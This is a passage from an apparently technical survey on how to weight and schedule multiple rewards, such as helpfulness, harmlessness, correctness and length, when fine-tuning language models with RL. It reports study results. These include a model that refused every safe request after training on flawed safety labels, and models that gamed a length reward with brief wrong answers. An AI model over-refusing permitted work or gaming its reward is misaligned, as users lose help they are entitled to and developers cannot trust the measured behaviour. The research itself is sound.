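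Most searches therefore cover one or two numbers. *TherapyGym* (2026), a project on therapy chatbots, gave nine skills a weight of 1 each, dropped two whose scores fell below a reliability cutoff, and searched only over the size of a safety penalty. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with the chosen penalty of 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1 often made training unstable. The paper links this to total rewards that turned negative early on, but a negative total does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The penalty may instead have outweighed the skill scores. Of the nonzero penalties tested, only 0.1 was stable, so the search found a workable value but provides little evidence about the best one.

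The weights for a single model can vary by prompt. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, selects weights between 0 and 3 by experiment for each type of data. For example, all benign tasks share one weight for tool use, and harmful tasks can have another.

### Fitting weights to overall preferences

Fitting avoids training a policy for every candidate. The developer takes pairs of answers that people have already compared, scores both answers with every reward model, and finds the weights whose total best predicts the choices. If Δₖ is the preferred answer's lead on reward k, which is negative when it scored lower, logistic regression minimises the average over all pairs of

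$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + \cdots)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the weighted total as the score, so there is only one weight to learn per reward model. Fitting the weights takes seconds once the scores have been computed. It also corrects for scale, because multiplying a reward model's scores by ten divides its fitted weight by ten.

Williams used this method to fit the weights described earlier. The rewards were based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements of which answer was better on each principle, and the weights on those of human annotators.

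A fitted weight measures how much a reward helps to predict the labels, which can differ from how much people value the quality it scores. A noisy reward model, for example, gets a smaller weight. When two rewards are strongly correlated, the regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, or even give one a negative weight. That probably doesn't explain the negative weight on Williams's sycophancy model, whose scores correlated only weakly with those for the other principles. Williams found that removing the negative weight slightly lowered accuracy on the dataset, but argued that it might still improve what developers care about. Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern about medicine, where people tend to prefer fluent, readable answers that may not be clinically correct. Weights fitted to such preferences would have the same bias.

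The exact weights may matter less than the choice of rewards. Williams also trained GPT-2-medium on combinations without fitted weights, such as the lowest or the median score, and the resulting models differed by no more than noise.

### Fitting weights to written rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights to a policy that OpenAI's researchers had written. They kept a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of features:

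$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Most features φᵢ are a grader language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". Each type of desired response had about 20 features.

The policy states which requests the model should answer and which it should refuse, and ranks possible replies. For a request that calls for refusal, the team generated one ideal refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental, perhaps, or illogical) and one answer containing the forbidden content. They did something similar for about 6,700 prompts and chose weights to minimise the average over ranked pairs of

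$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

If the better answer scores half a point higher than the other, the loss is 0.5, and once the gap reaches a full point the loss is zero. A logistic loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per category were enough. Most of the work is writing the policy and tuning the grader's instructions, for which the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand. Before starting RL, they could check how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in held-out data, and this check works equally well for weights set by hand. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* also notes that the approach adapts easily to new rules, since the grader is a fixed language model.

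In blind evaluations by members of the research team, the resulting model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%, and a model trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%. Mu and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights set by hand, from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for forbidden content. These generally caused more needless refusals than the fitted weights. When the team multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the model became about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer safe requests. The hand-set weights could therefore be the better choice for a developer who cares most about safety.

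The weights only partly encode the preferences of whoever wrote the policy. The policy ranks replies to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer. The mix of training prompts also affects that balance. Mu and colleagues found a clear tradeoff between safety and avoiding needless refusals when they changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer.

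*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) leaves more of the decision to a language model, which writes the criteria for each question and their weights. People still influence both through the model's instructions, which, for example, label brevity "optional" and safety checks "essential". Under the instructions, omitting an essential point invalidates the response, but if the scores are simply added, the omission only lowers the total.

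### When the weights don't set the priority

A developer who lowers a weight expects the model to give that quality less priority. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B and the two mathematics rewards described earlier, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps. They then repeated the runs with a conditional length reward, which pays only if the answer is also correct. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over the limit:

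| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the length weight had almost no effect on length. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems and the team sampled 16 answers to each, so 0.2% is one answer and 1.5% is seven. The fluctuations between weights of 1 and 0.5 could easily be noise. Violations clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25, and they were still far below the untrained model's 85.6%.

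Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p_short if it stays within the limit and p_long if it doesn't. Under a plain sum with length weight w, a short answer earns p_short + w on average and a long one earns p_long, so going over the limit pays only if

$$p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}} > w$$

At a weight of 0.5, the extra length must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 changes little. Under the conditional reward, a short answer earns (1 + w)p_short, and going over the limit pays if

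$$\frac{p_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{short}}} > 1 + w$$

Take a hard problem that the model solves 10% of the time with a short answer and 30% with a long one. The plain reward favours the short answer at every weight tested, because the gain is only 20 points. The conditional reward favours the long answer at every weight tested, because the chance of success triples. On an easy problem, with chances of 90% and 95%, both rewards favour the short answer. This fits the results for GDPO at equal weights, where the conditional reward raised violations to 12.3% on AIME but only 1.4% on the easier MATH benchmark. (GDPO's normalisation shifts the exact thresholds.)

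The conditional reward also improved accuracy. At equal weights, GDPO's score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. None of the eight runs with the plain reward had matched the untrained model. Liu and colleagues add that changing the weights now had more predictable effects. Violations on AIME did rise with every cut in the weight, but with GDPO nearly all of the increase came between 1 and 0.75, and the two further cuts added less than a point. With GRPO, the increase was spread more evenly across the cuts.

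It isn't clear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the condition itself, because a conditional reward is also a weaker incentive to be brief and the team tested no plain weight below 0.25. A plain weight of 0.1 would let the model go over the limit for any gain above 10 points and might recover much of the accuracy.

### Why an easy reward comes first

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference in difficulty between the rewards. When they trained the smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on the plain rewards, the length reward rose to its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell.

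GRPO and GDPO can learn from a reward only when it varies within a group of answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one, and correctness contributes nothing to the updates from those groups. If 40% of the model's answers are short enough, almost every group contains both short and long ones. Even with its weight halved, the length reward then contributes more overall than correctness does at full weight, because correctness varies in only 15% of groups.

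Shortening answers also takes a similar change on every prompt, so updates from different problems reinforce one another, while each kind of problem may need its own improvement in reasoning. A lower weight on the length reward may slow how quickly the model learns to be brief without preventing it. Once every answer in a group is short enough, the length reward has no effect at any weight, and correctness can recover.

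Making the length reward conditional on correctness removes the shortcut of giving a brief wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the 7B model, correctness then dipped only slightly before recovering. In *Think Right* (2025), favouring shorter answers sharply reduced accuracy as well as length, so the researchers softened the length reward and gave it only for correct answers. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also makes its conciseness reward conditional on correctness when training a specialist model. Its GDPO baseline gets the unconditional reward, on the grounds that the weights should prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, so the comparison may understate how well GDPO can perform.

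The condition needs care. A harmlessness reward that paid only for helpful answers would give nothing to a well-judged refusal.

### Telling a wrong weight from other faults

When a trained model has the wrong balance, changing a weight may not help if a reward model is flawed, and may make matters worse. In Mu and colleagues' first run with human safety labels, the model had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation. The cause was a shortage of bad refusals in the reward model's training data, though the result looked like too much weight on safety. Safety data made up only 1% of the training set, and only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added bad refusals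 to the data and retrained the reward model.

A developer can catch this kind of fault before RL by scoring pairs with an obvious winner, such as a helpful answer and a needless refusal. After RL, the developer can have a judge not used in training rate the answers on one quality at a time. If a reward has risen but the judge's ratings for that quality have not, the reward model is probably at fault, and giving it more weight will strengthen the wrong incentive. Wang and colleagues used two such judges, a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the one used in RL. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model can share its errors, so human raters or an unrelated model are safer.

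A developer can detect a scale problem by comparing the intended weights with the effective weights on the current policy's answers. Scale is the likely cause if the balance between rewards shifts after someone retrains a reward model, or if the balance is wrong on only one type of prompt. Xu and colleagues argue that fixed weights fail in medical training, but part of the problem they describe comes from mismatched scales, which normalisation can fix while the weights stay fixed.

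The developer should also look for rewards that rarely vary within a group, since a weight has no effect when its reward is the same for every response in the group. Easier prompts or larger groups can help with a reward that the model rarely earns.

If the rewards pass all these checks and people still dislike the balance, the weight is probably wrong. Two short runs, one with the weight halved and one with it doubled, should then move the model in opposite directions. If the resulting models barely differ, the developer will probably have to redefine the reward, as Liu and colleagues did with length.

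## Should the weights change during training?

A model learns some rewards faster than others, which fixed weights don't account for. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with one reward at a time. Training for brevity alone produced the shortest answers at about step 165, while training for clarity alone brought improvements until after step 240. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool-calling run in which correctness levelled off by about step 30 and most of the improvement in formatting came later.

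He and colleagues argue that a reward the model has already learned adds mostly noise. In their example, four answers to one prompt all score close to the maximum on the learned reward, with meaningless differences of a few hundredths. Only one answer earns anything on the other reward. Its score of 0.04 is 0.03 above the group's average, but it is also 0.03 below average on the learned reward, so the two cancel and GRPO gives it an advantage of zero. The highest advantage, 1.63, goes to an answer that earns nothing on the other reward and scores slightly higher on the learned one by chance.

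How much changing the weights matters depends on the algorithm and the reward. In a plain sum, a reward's effective weight already shrinks as its scores converge, but GDPO undoes this by normalising each reward separately. The remaining differences in scores can be informative. For example, if 1% of answers still fail a safety check, those failures may be the most useful examples in the batch.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

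An early way to move a weight automatically was to derive it from a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Crowdworkers' safety labels fixed the cost model's zero point, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. The policy then had to earn as much helpfulness reward as possible while keeping

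$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where C is the cost and d sets how strict the limit is. In the later rounds d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. For a single answer, a cost of −3 means that the cost model puts the chance of its being safe at 95%.

The usual way to enforce such a limit is to train on R − λC, where R is the helpfulness reward and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on harm. Dai and colleagues updated λ alongside the policy:

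$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

The weight λ rises when average harm exceeds the limit (J_C > 0) and falls when harm is below it, but updating its logarithm keeps it above zero. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and average harm two points over the limit, one update raises λ to 1.08. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the more common version, which adds a multiple of the excess to λ itself and replaces any negative result with zero. With that version, the policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only at convergence.

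The limit applies to the average cost, because RL can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe. If 90% of answers have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3 and the policy meets the limit.

Over three rounds, each with new preference data, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53% to 2.5% on the team's test prompts. To test the effect of moving the weight, Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared these models with the starting model. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided those extremes but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

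This search is wider than those in most later papers, but it is coarse in the range that matters, with no weights tested between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. No fixed-weight run used the value that λ had reached. The largest fixed weights may also have been at a disadvantage, because Safe RLHF divides its total by 1 + λ, while the formula for the fixed-weight runs does not. If both used the same KL settings, the penalty at ν = 100 was about 50 times weaker relative to the reward.

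### The multiplier is itself a fixed weight

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the form of the solution to a constrained problem with a KL penalty. If some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, the best permitted policy for one limit is the optimum for an ordinary weighted sum, r + λ*h. Here r is the helpfulness reward, h is the safety score minus the required level, and λ* is the optimal multiplier. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) derives the same result.

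In the earlier example with a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, suppose the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.3, with β = 0.2 and a weight of 1 on helpfulness. The multiplier on harmlessness that just meets this limit is 0.81, which gives an average helpfulness of 0.67. Fixing the weights at 1 and 0.81 from the start would have produced exactly the same policy, so the benefit of the constraint is that the developer doesn't need to know the 0.81 in advance.

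Huang and colleagues find it without any RL. They sample answers from the reference policy, score them, and choose the non-negative λ that minimises

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

The slope of D is the average of h under the policy that λ would produce. Minimising D therefore raises λ until the limit just holds, or leaves λ at zero if the limit already holds there. D is convex, so a simple optimiser works. The developer then trains the policy once with fixed weights. This avoids updating λ and the policy together, which Huang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and often unstable. The estimate probably gets worse when β is small, because the exponential then depends on rare high-scoring answers that the sample may miss.

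A limit on harm is also more practical than a weight because it still means the same thing after the developer changes the reference policy or retrains the helpfulness model. Keeping the old weight after such a change will produce a different balance between helpfulness and harm.

The equivalence relies on the KL penalty, which gives each set of weights a single best policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that multipliers also lead to the right optimal value in RL more generally. Even so, the right multipliers may not be enough to recover the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third. No fixed weighting reliably produces such a policy, and the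 usual multiplier updates don't converge to one either. Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. (Later sections return to what happens without a KL penalty.)

### Rewarding progress on the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues propose two methods that need no limit. One keeps a record of the best trade-offs that earlier checkpoints achieved on validation problems. After each step it measures ΔHV, the amount by which the newest checkpoint increases the hypervolume, meaning the volume of reward space that the recorded checkpoints dominate. It then multiplies every answer's weighted total in the next batch by

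$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing, and approaches 2 for a very large gain. The ratio between the rewards never changes, despite the name "hypervolume-guided weight adaptation". With GRPO, the multiplier should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all the answers share. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, doesn't do this division, so the multiplier works more like a change in learning rate.

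The other method does change the ratios. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each reward, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest, and updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

before rescaling them to sum to one. Here η is a learning rate and μ damps the changes. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. Suppose the gradients are (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 0) for clarity and (0, 1) for conciseness. They sum to (3, 1), so the three products are 6, 3 and 1. With η/μ = 0.1, equal weights become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

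Lu and colleagues present this method as suitable when nobody has specified preferences, but they derive it to improve the equally weighted sum of all the objectives. Equal weighting is also a preference, and it depends on the scale of each reward.

They tested both methods on Qwen3-8B with 0-or-1 rewards for a correct answer, for a shorter response than the recent average, and for clear steps (checked by looking for words such as "first" and "second"). The fixed-weight baselines used only three weight vectors. The gradient-based experiments had their own baselines, with a different learning-rate schedule and clipping effectively switched off. The GRPO results below give accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on each run's front:

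| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Fixed, first set-up | Hypervolume-guided | Fixed, second set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% / 701 / 0.962 | 85.0% / 619 / 0.970 | 83.6% / 831 / 0.948 |
| Equal | 83.2% / 687 / 0.935 | 82.5% / 683 / 0.955 | 83.0% / 861 / 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% / 650 / 0.970 | 84.0% / 731 / 0.967 | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 |

The gradient-based method scored 83.6% on accuracy, 650 on length and 0.980 on clarity. It clearly beat fixed weights in the same set-up on length and clarity, while accuracy was about the same. But fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 in the first set-up did almost exactly as well, so the schedule and clipping seem to have mattered about as much as the weighting.

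The hypervolume results are mixed. Across GRPO, REINFORCE and a third algorithm, RLOO, the method beat its baseline on all three measures in four of nine comparisons. If the multiplier cancels in GRPO, the differences in the table's first two columns of results show how much two runs can vary by chance. For REINFORCE, where convergence varied widely between identical runs, the team repeated each run three times and reported the one that converged fastest.

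With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached its front in 62.6 steps on average, compared with 71.5 for fixed weights. However, the method needs a separate gradient for each reward, and in tests by He and colleagues, computing these for two rewards made a step take 2.6 to 2.9 times as long.

### Weighting by spread

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), which He and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only the mean and standard deviation of each reward in the current batch. Their ratio σ/μ is the coefficient of variation, and each reward's weight is its share of the total:

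$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

If 98% of answers pass one check and 20% pass another, the coefficients of variation are 0.14 and 2, so the weights are 0.07 and 0.93. SAW applies the weights to the raw rewards in GRPO and to the normalised rewards in GDPO. The method adds less than 3% to training time.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call tools with a correctness reward and a format reward. Overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard was:

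| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

SAW came first in every row, but its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. The averages cover four evaluations of each model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. On summarising Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The judge was the same language model that had supplied the training rewards.

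Adding a constant to every reward score changes the mean but not the standard deviation, so it changes the coefficient of variation. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, yet under SAW it affects the weights and therefore the policy. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in the tool-calling runs they shifted the correctness reward, which runs from −3 to 3, so that its minimum was just above zero. The shift also reduced the reward's coefficient of variation.

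A low coefficient doesn't prove that the model has mastered a reward. If every answer scores 0.5 out of 1, the coefficient is zero and the reward loses all its weight, even though half the possible improvement remains.

### Weighting by room for improvement

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure the remaining room directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, dates from August 2026. It takes the batch's average reward as a fraction s of the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest, and multiplies the reward's chosen weight by

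$$(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

before adding the separately normalised rewards. With γ = 0 the method is GDPO. Suppose the length reward averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, with equal starting weights. Correctness then gets 1.9 times the weight of length at γ = 0.25, 6.4 times at γ = 0.75 and 12 times at γ = 1.

This can change an answer's advantage from positive to negative. For example, GDPO gives a positive advantage to a short, wrong answer whose normalised length score is twice as far above zero as its normalised correctness score is below. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which the advantage changes sign, which is 0.28 in this example.

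On mathematics problems, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. On programming problems, it raised the pass rate on three of four benchmarks, but on two of those three its programs crashed or failed to compile more often.

A more informative experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B three times with each method, and scored the results on the two rewards used in training:

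| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

As γ rises, correctness goes up and the length reward goes down at every step. A developer could expect a similar trade-off from lowering a fixed length weight. That trade-off makes it harder to explain the difference between SAW and SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, where correctness differs by 2.3 points at nearly the same length reward. The gap was similar on four outside benchmarks, where SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% and SAW 47.4% with answers of almost identical length. SA-MRPO was also the only trained method there to beat the untrained model's 47.8%, and it used 856 tokens per answer compared with the untrained model's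 2,212. The averages come from two runs of SA-MRPO and three of SAW, with standard deviations of about two points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the argument about noise. While training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they set the length reward to zero for a random-looking 30% of answers. Compared with a clean run, correctness fell by 5.9 points with GDPO, 2.3 with SAW, and 2.1 to 2.7 with SA-MRPO. These are single runs, but they support the idea that giving an easy reward less weight protects the harder one from noise.

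### Better training or new trade-offs?

Changing the weights during training could help in three ways. Training might arrive at better weights than the developer would have picked. Changing the weights along the way might produce a policy that optimises its rewards more fully. It might also produce a trade-off that no fixed weights can. Lu and colleagues argue for changing the weights partly for this last reason, since they hold that language models' Pareto fronts are non-convex, a claim examined later.

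If training with a KL penalty reached the exact optimum, changing the weights before settling on final values would give the same policy as using those final values throughout. Any benefit beyond the choice of final weights must therefore come from how real training falls short of the optimum.

The most direct test is to train again from the start with the weights fixed at their final values from a dynamic run. None of these comparisons includes that run. For SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, the scores in the table imply that correctness ended with about 3.9 times the weight of length, so the natural control is GDPO with a length weight of about 0.26. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments, cutting GDPO's fixed length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised accuracy on AIME by only 1.6 points. This suggests that timing may matter as well as the final ratio, but the comparison is weak because their model had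 a different starting point and a looser length reward.

Lu and colleagues report that with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate and their methods brought limited gains. If dynamic weights could reach trade-offs that fixed weights can't, the benefit should be easiest to see when objectives conflict, as brevity and accuracy did here. The evidence so far is more consistent with dynamic weighting improving optimisation or finding better weights.

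### What moving weights cost

Changing the weights during training changes the objective, so the weighted total at step 400 isn't comparable with the total at step 100. The total may rise only because weight has moved towards a reward with higher scores. Developers therefore can't use it to decide when to stop training.

Methods that adjust the weights automatically also have settings to tune. Dai and colleagues chose a limit, a starting λ and a learning rate for λ, and changed them between rounds. Lu and colleagues tried four formulas for the hypervolume bonus, and several learning rates, schedules and values of μ for the gradient-based method. SA-MRPO had its best average accuracy at γ = 0.5 in one experiment, while Wang and colleagues settled on 0.75 in another. A fair comparison with fixed weights would tune the fixed weights just as much.

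The most serious drawback is that training may end with priorities nobody chose. In Lu and colleagues' gradient-based run, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2 because of how the gradients aligned. The same rule would keep reducing the weight of a harmlessness reward that conflicted with several others. SAW and SA-MRPO reduce a reward's weight when its scores are high, which is risky if rare failures matter most. If harmlessness averages 0.99 and helpfulness 0.6, SA-MRPO with γ = 1 and equal starting weights gives helpfulness 40 times the weight of harmlessness. The weight on harmlessness recovers if its score drops, but Wang and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee that a satisfied objective stays satisfied.

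A Lagrange multiplier also falls once the policy is within its limit, but the developer chooses the level at which the multiplier starts to rise again. A constraint is therefore safer for harmlessness, and SAW or SA-MRPO is better kept for qualities such as format and length, where an occasional lapse does little damage.

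## How is a range of weights swept to map the trade-offs?

Developers may not know which balance is best until they can compare several trained models, or they may want to offer users more than one balance. In both cases, they usually run a weight sweep, training policies at many weight vectors and recording how each one performs.

### The plain sweep

The developer first fixes the reward scales, because changing a scale partway through would change what the weights mean. The developer then chooses a grid of weight vectors. With two rewards, the helpfulness weight might go from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with harmlessness getting the remainder. For each weight vector, the developer does a separate RL run with the same starting model, β and number of steps. Finally, the developer scores every policy's answers to held-out prompts on each reward separately, and discards any policy that another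 one dominates. The remaining policies are an estimate of the Pareto front.

These scores are noisy, so a policy may score slightly worse than another on both rewards by chance. Repeating the run for one weight vector with two or three random seeds shows how large a difference must be to stand out from the noise.

With K rewards and weights in steps of 1/m, the number of weight vectors is

$$\binom{m+K-1}{K-1}$$

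A grid with steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs with two rewards, 66 with three, 286 with four and 1,001 with five. Coarser steps reduce the number of runs, but it still grows quickly as rewards are added. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used a single adjustable model that only had to be evaluated at each weight vector. Even so, it used steps of 0.2 for five rewards, which took 126 evaluations, and 0.25 for ten rewards, which took 715. Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in the weights can produce a very different policy, so a coarse grid can also miss much of the range of trade-offs.

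### Scoring a sweep with hypervolume

To compare two sweeps, researchers usually calculate the hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more than two rewards) that a set of policies dominates, measured from a reference point worse than all of them. Suppose one sweep produces a policy that scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another that scores 2 and 9. From a reference point of (0, 0), each policy dominates a rectangle with an area of 18. The rectangles overlap in a 2 × 2 square, so the hypervolume is 18 + 18 − 4 = 32.

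A second sweep produces two moderate policies, at (6, 5) and (5, 6). Its hypervolume is 30 + 30 − 25 = 35, so it ranks above the first. But if the reference point is (−1, −1), the ranking reverses, because the first sweep gets 30 + 30 − 9 = 51 and the second gets 42 + 42 − 36 = 48. Lowering the reference point favors extreme policies.

Changing the units can have the same effect. If both rewards are ten times larger and the reference point stays at (−1, −1), the hypervolumes are 3,381 and 3,621, so the second sweep ranks higher again. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) along with the rewards would preserve the original ranking, though the hypervolumes would be 100 times larger. A hypervolume therefore means little without its reference point and reward scales. Zhong and colleagues report 915 for one version of their model and 0.322 for another, mainly because they measured the first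 in reward model scores and the second in accuracy.

If every policy in one set is dominated by some policy in another, the second set always has the larger hypervolume. *LEMUR* (2026) recommends reading hypervolume alongside sparsity, a measure of the gaps between neighbouring policies. Sparsity is misleading on its own, because a sweep that produced the same policy every time would have no gaps.

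### Why even weights give uneven policies

Changing the weights shifts the policy most where its answers differ most in r₁ − r₂, and has little effect near either end of the range. Evenly spaced weights therefore tend to produce clusters of similar policies at the ends and wide gaps in the middle.

The earlier example with a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal shows this clearly. At β = 0.2, six evenly spaced weights give:

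| Helpfulness weight | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Distance from previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The middle step covers 39% of the front's length, while the first and last cover 7% each. To space the six policies evenly, the developer would need weights of about 0, 0.33, 0.45, 0.55, 0.67 and 1.

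Finding those weights was easy here because the optimum has a formula. With a real language model, the developer would have to train the policies to find out where they land. SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), which Jiang and colleagues published in May 2026, gets around this by adjusting the weights while the policies are still training. It works with two rewards and N + 1 policies:

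1. Start with evenly spaced weights.
2. Train each policy briefly at its current weight, continuing from its last checkpoint.
3. Measure every policy's average rewards, and add up the straight-line distances between neighbours. Dividing by the total gives Φ̃(w), the estimated fraction of the front that lies between weight 0 and weight w.
4. Draw a smooth rising curve through these values and blend it with the previous estimate: Φ_new = αΦ̃ + (1 − α)Φ_old. Jiang and colleagues mostly use α = 0.3.
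5. Read off the weights at which Φ_new equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Return to step 2 with these weights.

In the example, the first estimate puts 7% of the front below a weight of 0.2 and 31% below 0.4. If straight lines replace the smooth curve, blending moves the second weight from 0.2 to about 0.24 and the third from 0.4 to about 0.42. Later rounds move them closer to 0.33 and 0.45. Blending deliberately slows these shifts because the early measurements come from half-trained policies.

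Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², so using twice as many policies cuts the floor to about a quarter. (The proof relies on a convexity argument, which a later section examines.)

A small language model test of SURF used PPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. Both the even sweep and SURF trained six policies for 12 epochs each after a shared warm start. SURF adjusted the four middle weights during the last seven epochs.

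| Measure | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in gaps (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Longest gap ÷ shortest gap | 5.9 | 2.9 |

The improvement in spacing is fairly convincing. The hypervolume gain is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation batches, which was about 0.3 and doesn't include variation between training runs. The evaluation prompts also came from the training split. SURF probably produces a better-spread set of policies for the same budget, but this experiment doesn't establish that the policies themselves are better.

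### A small portfolio for every weight vector

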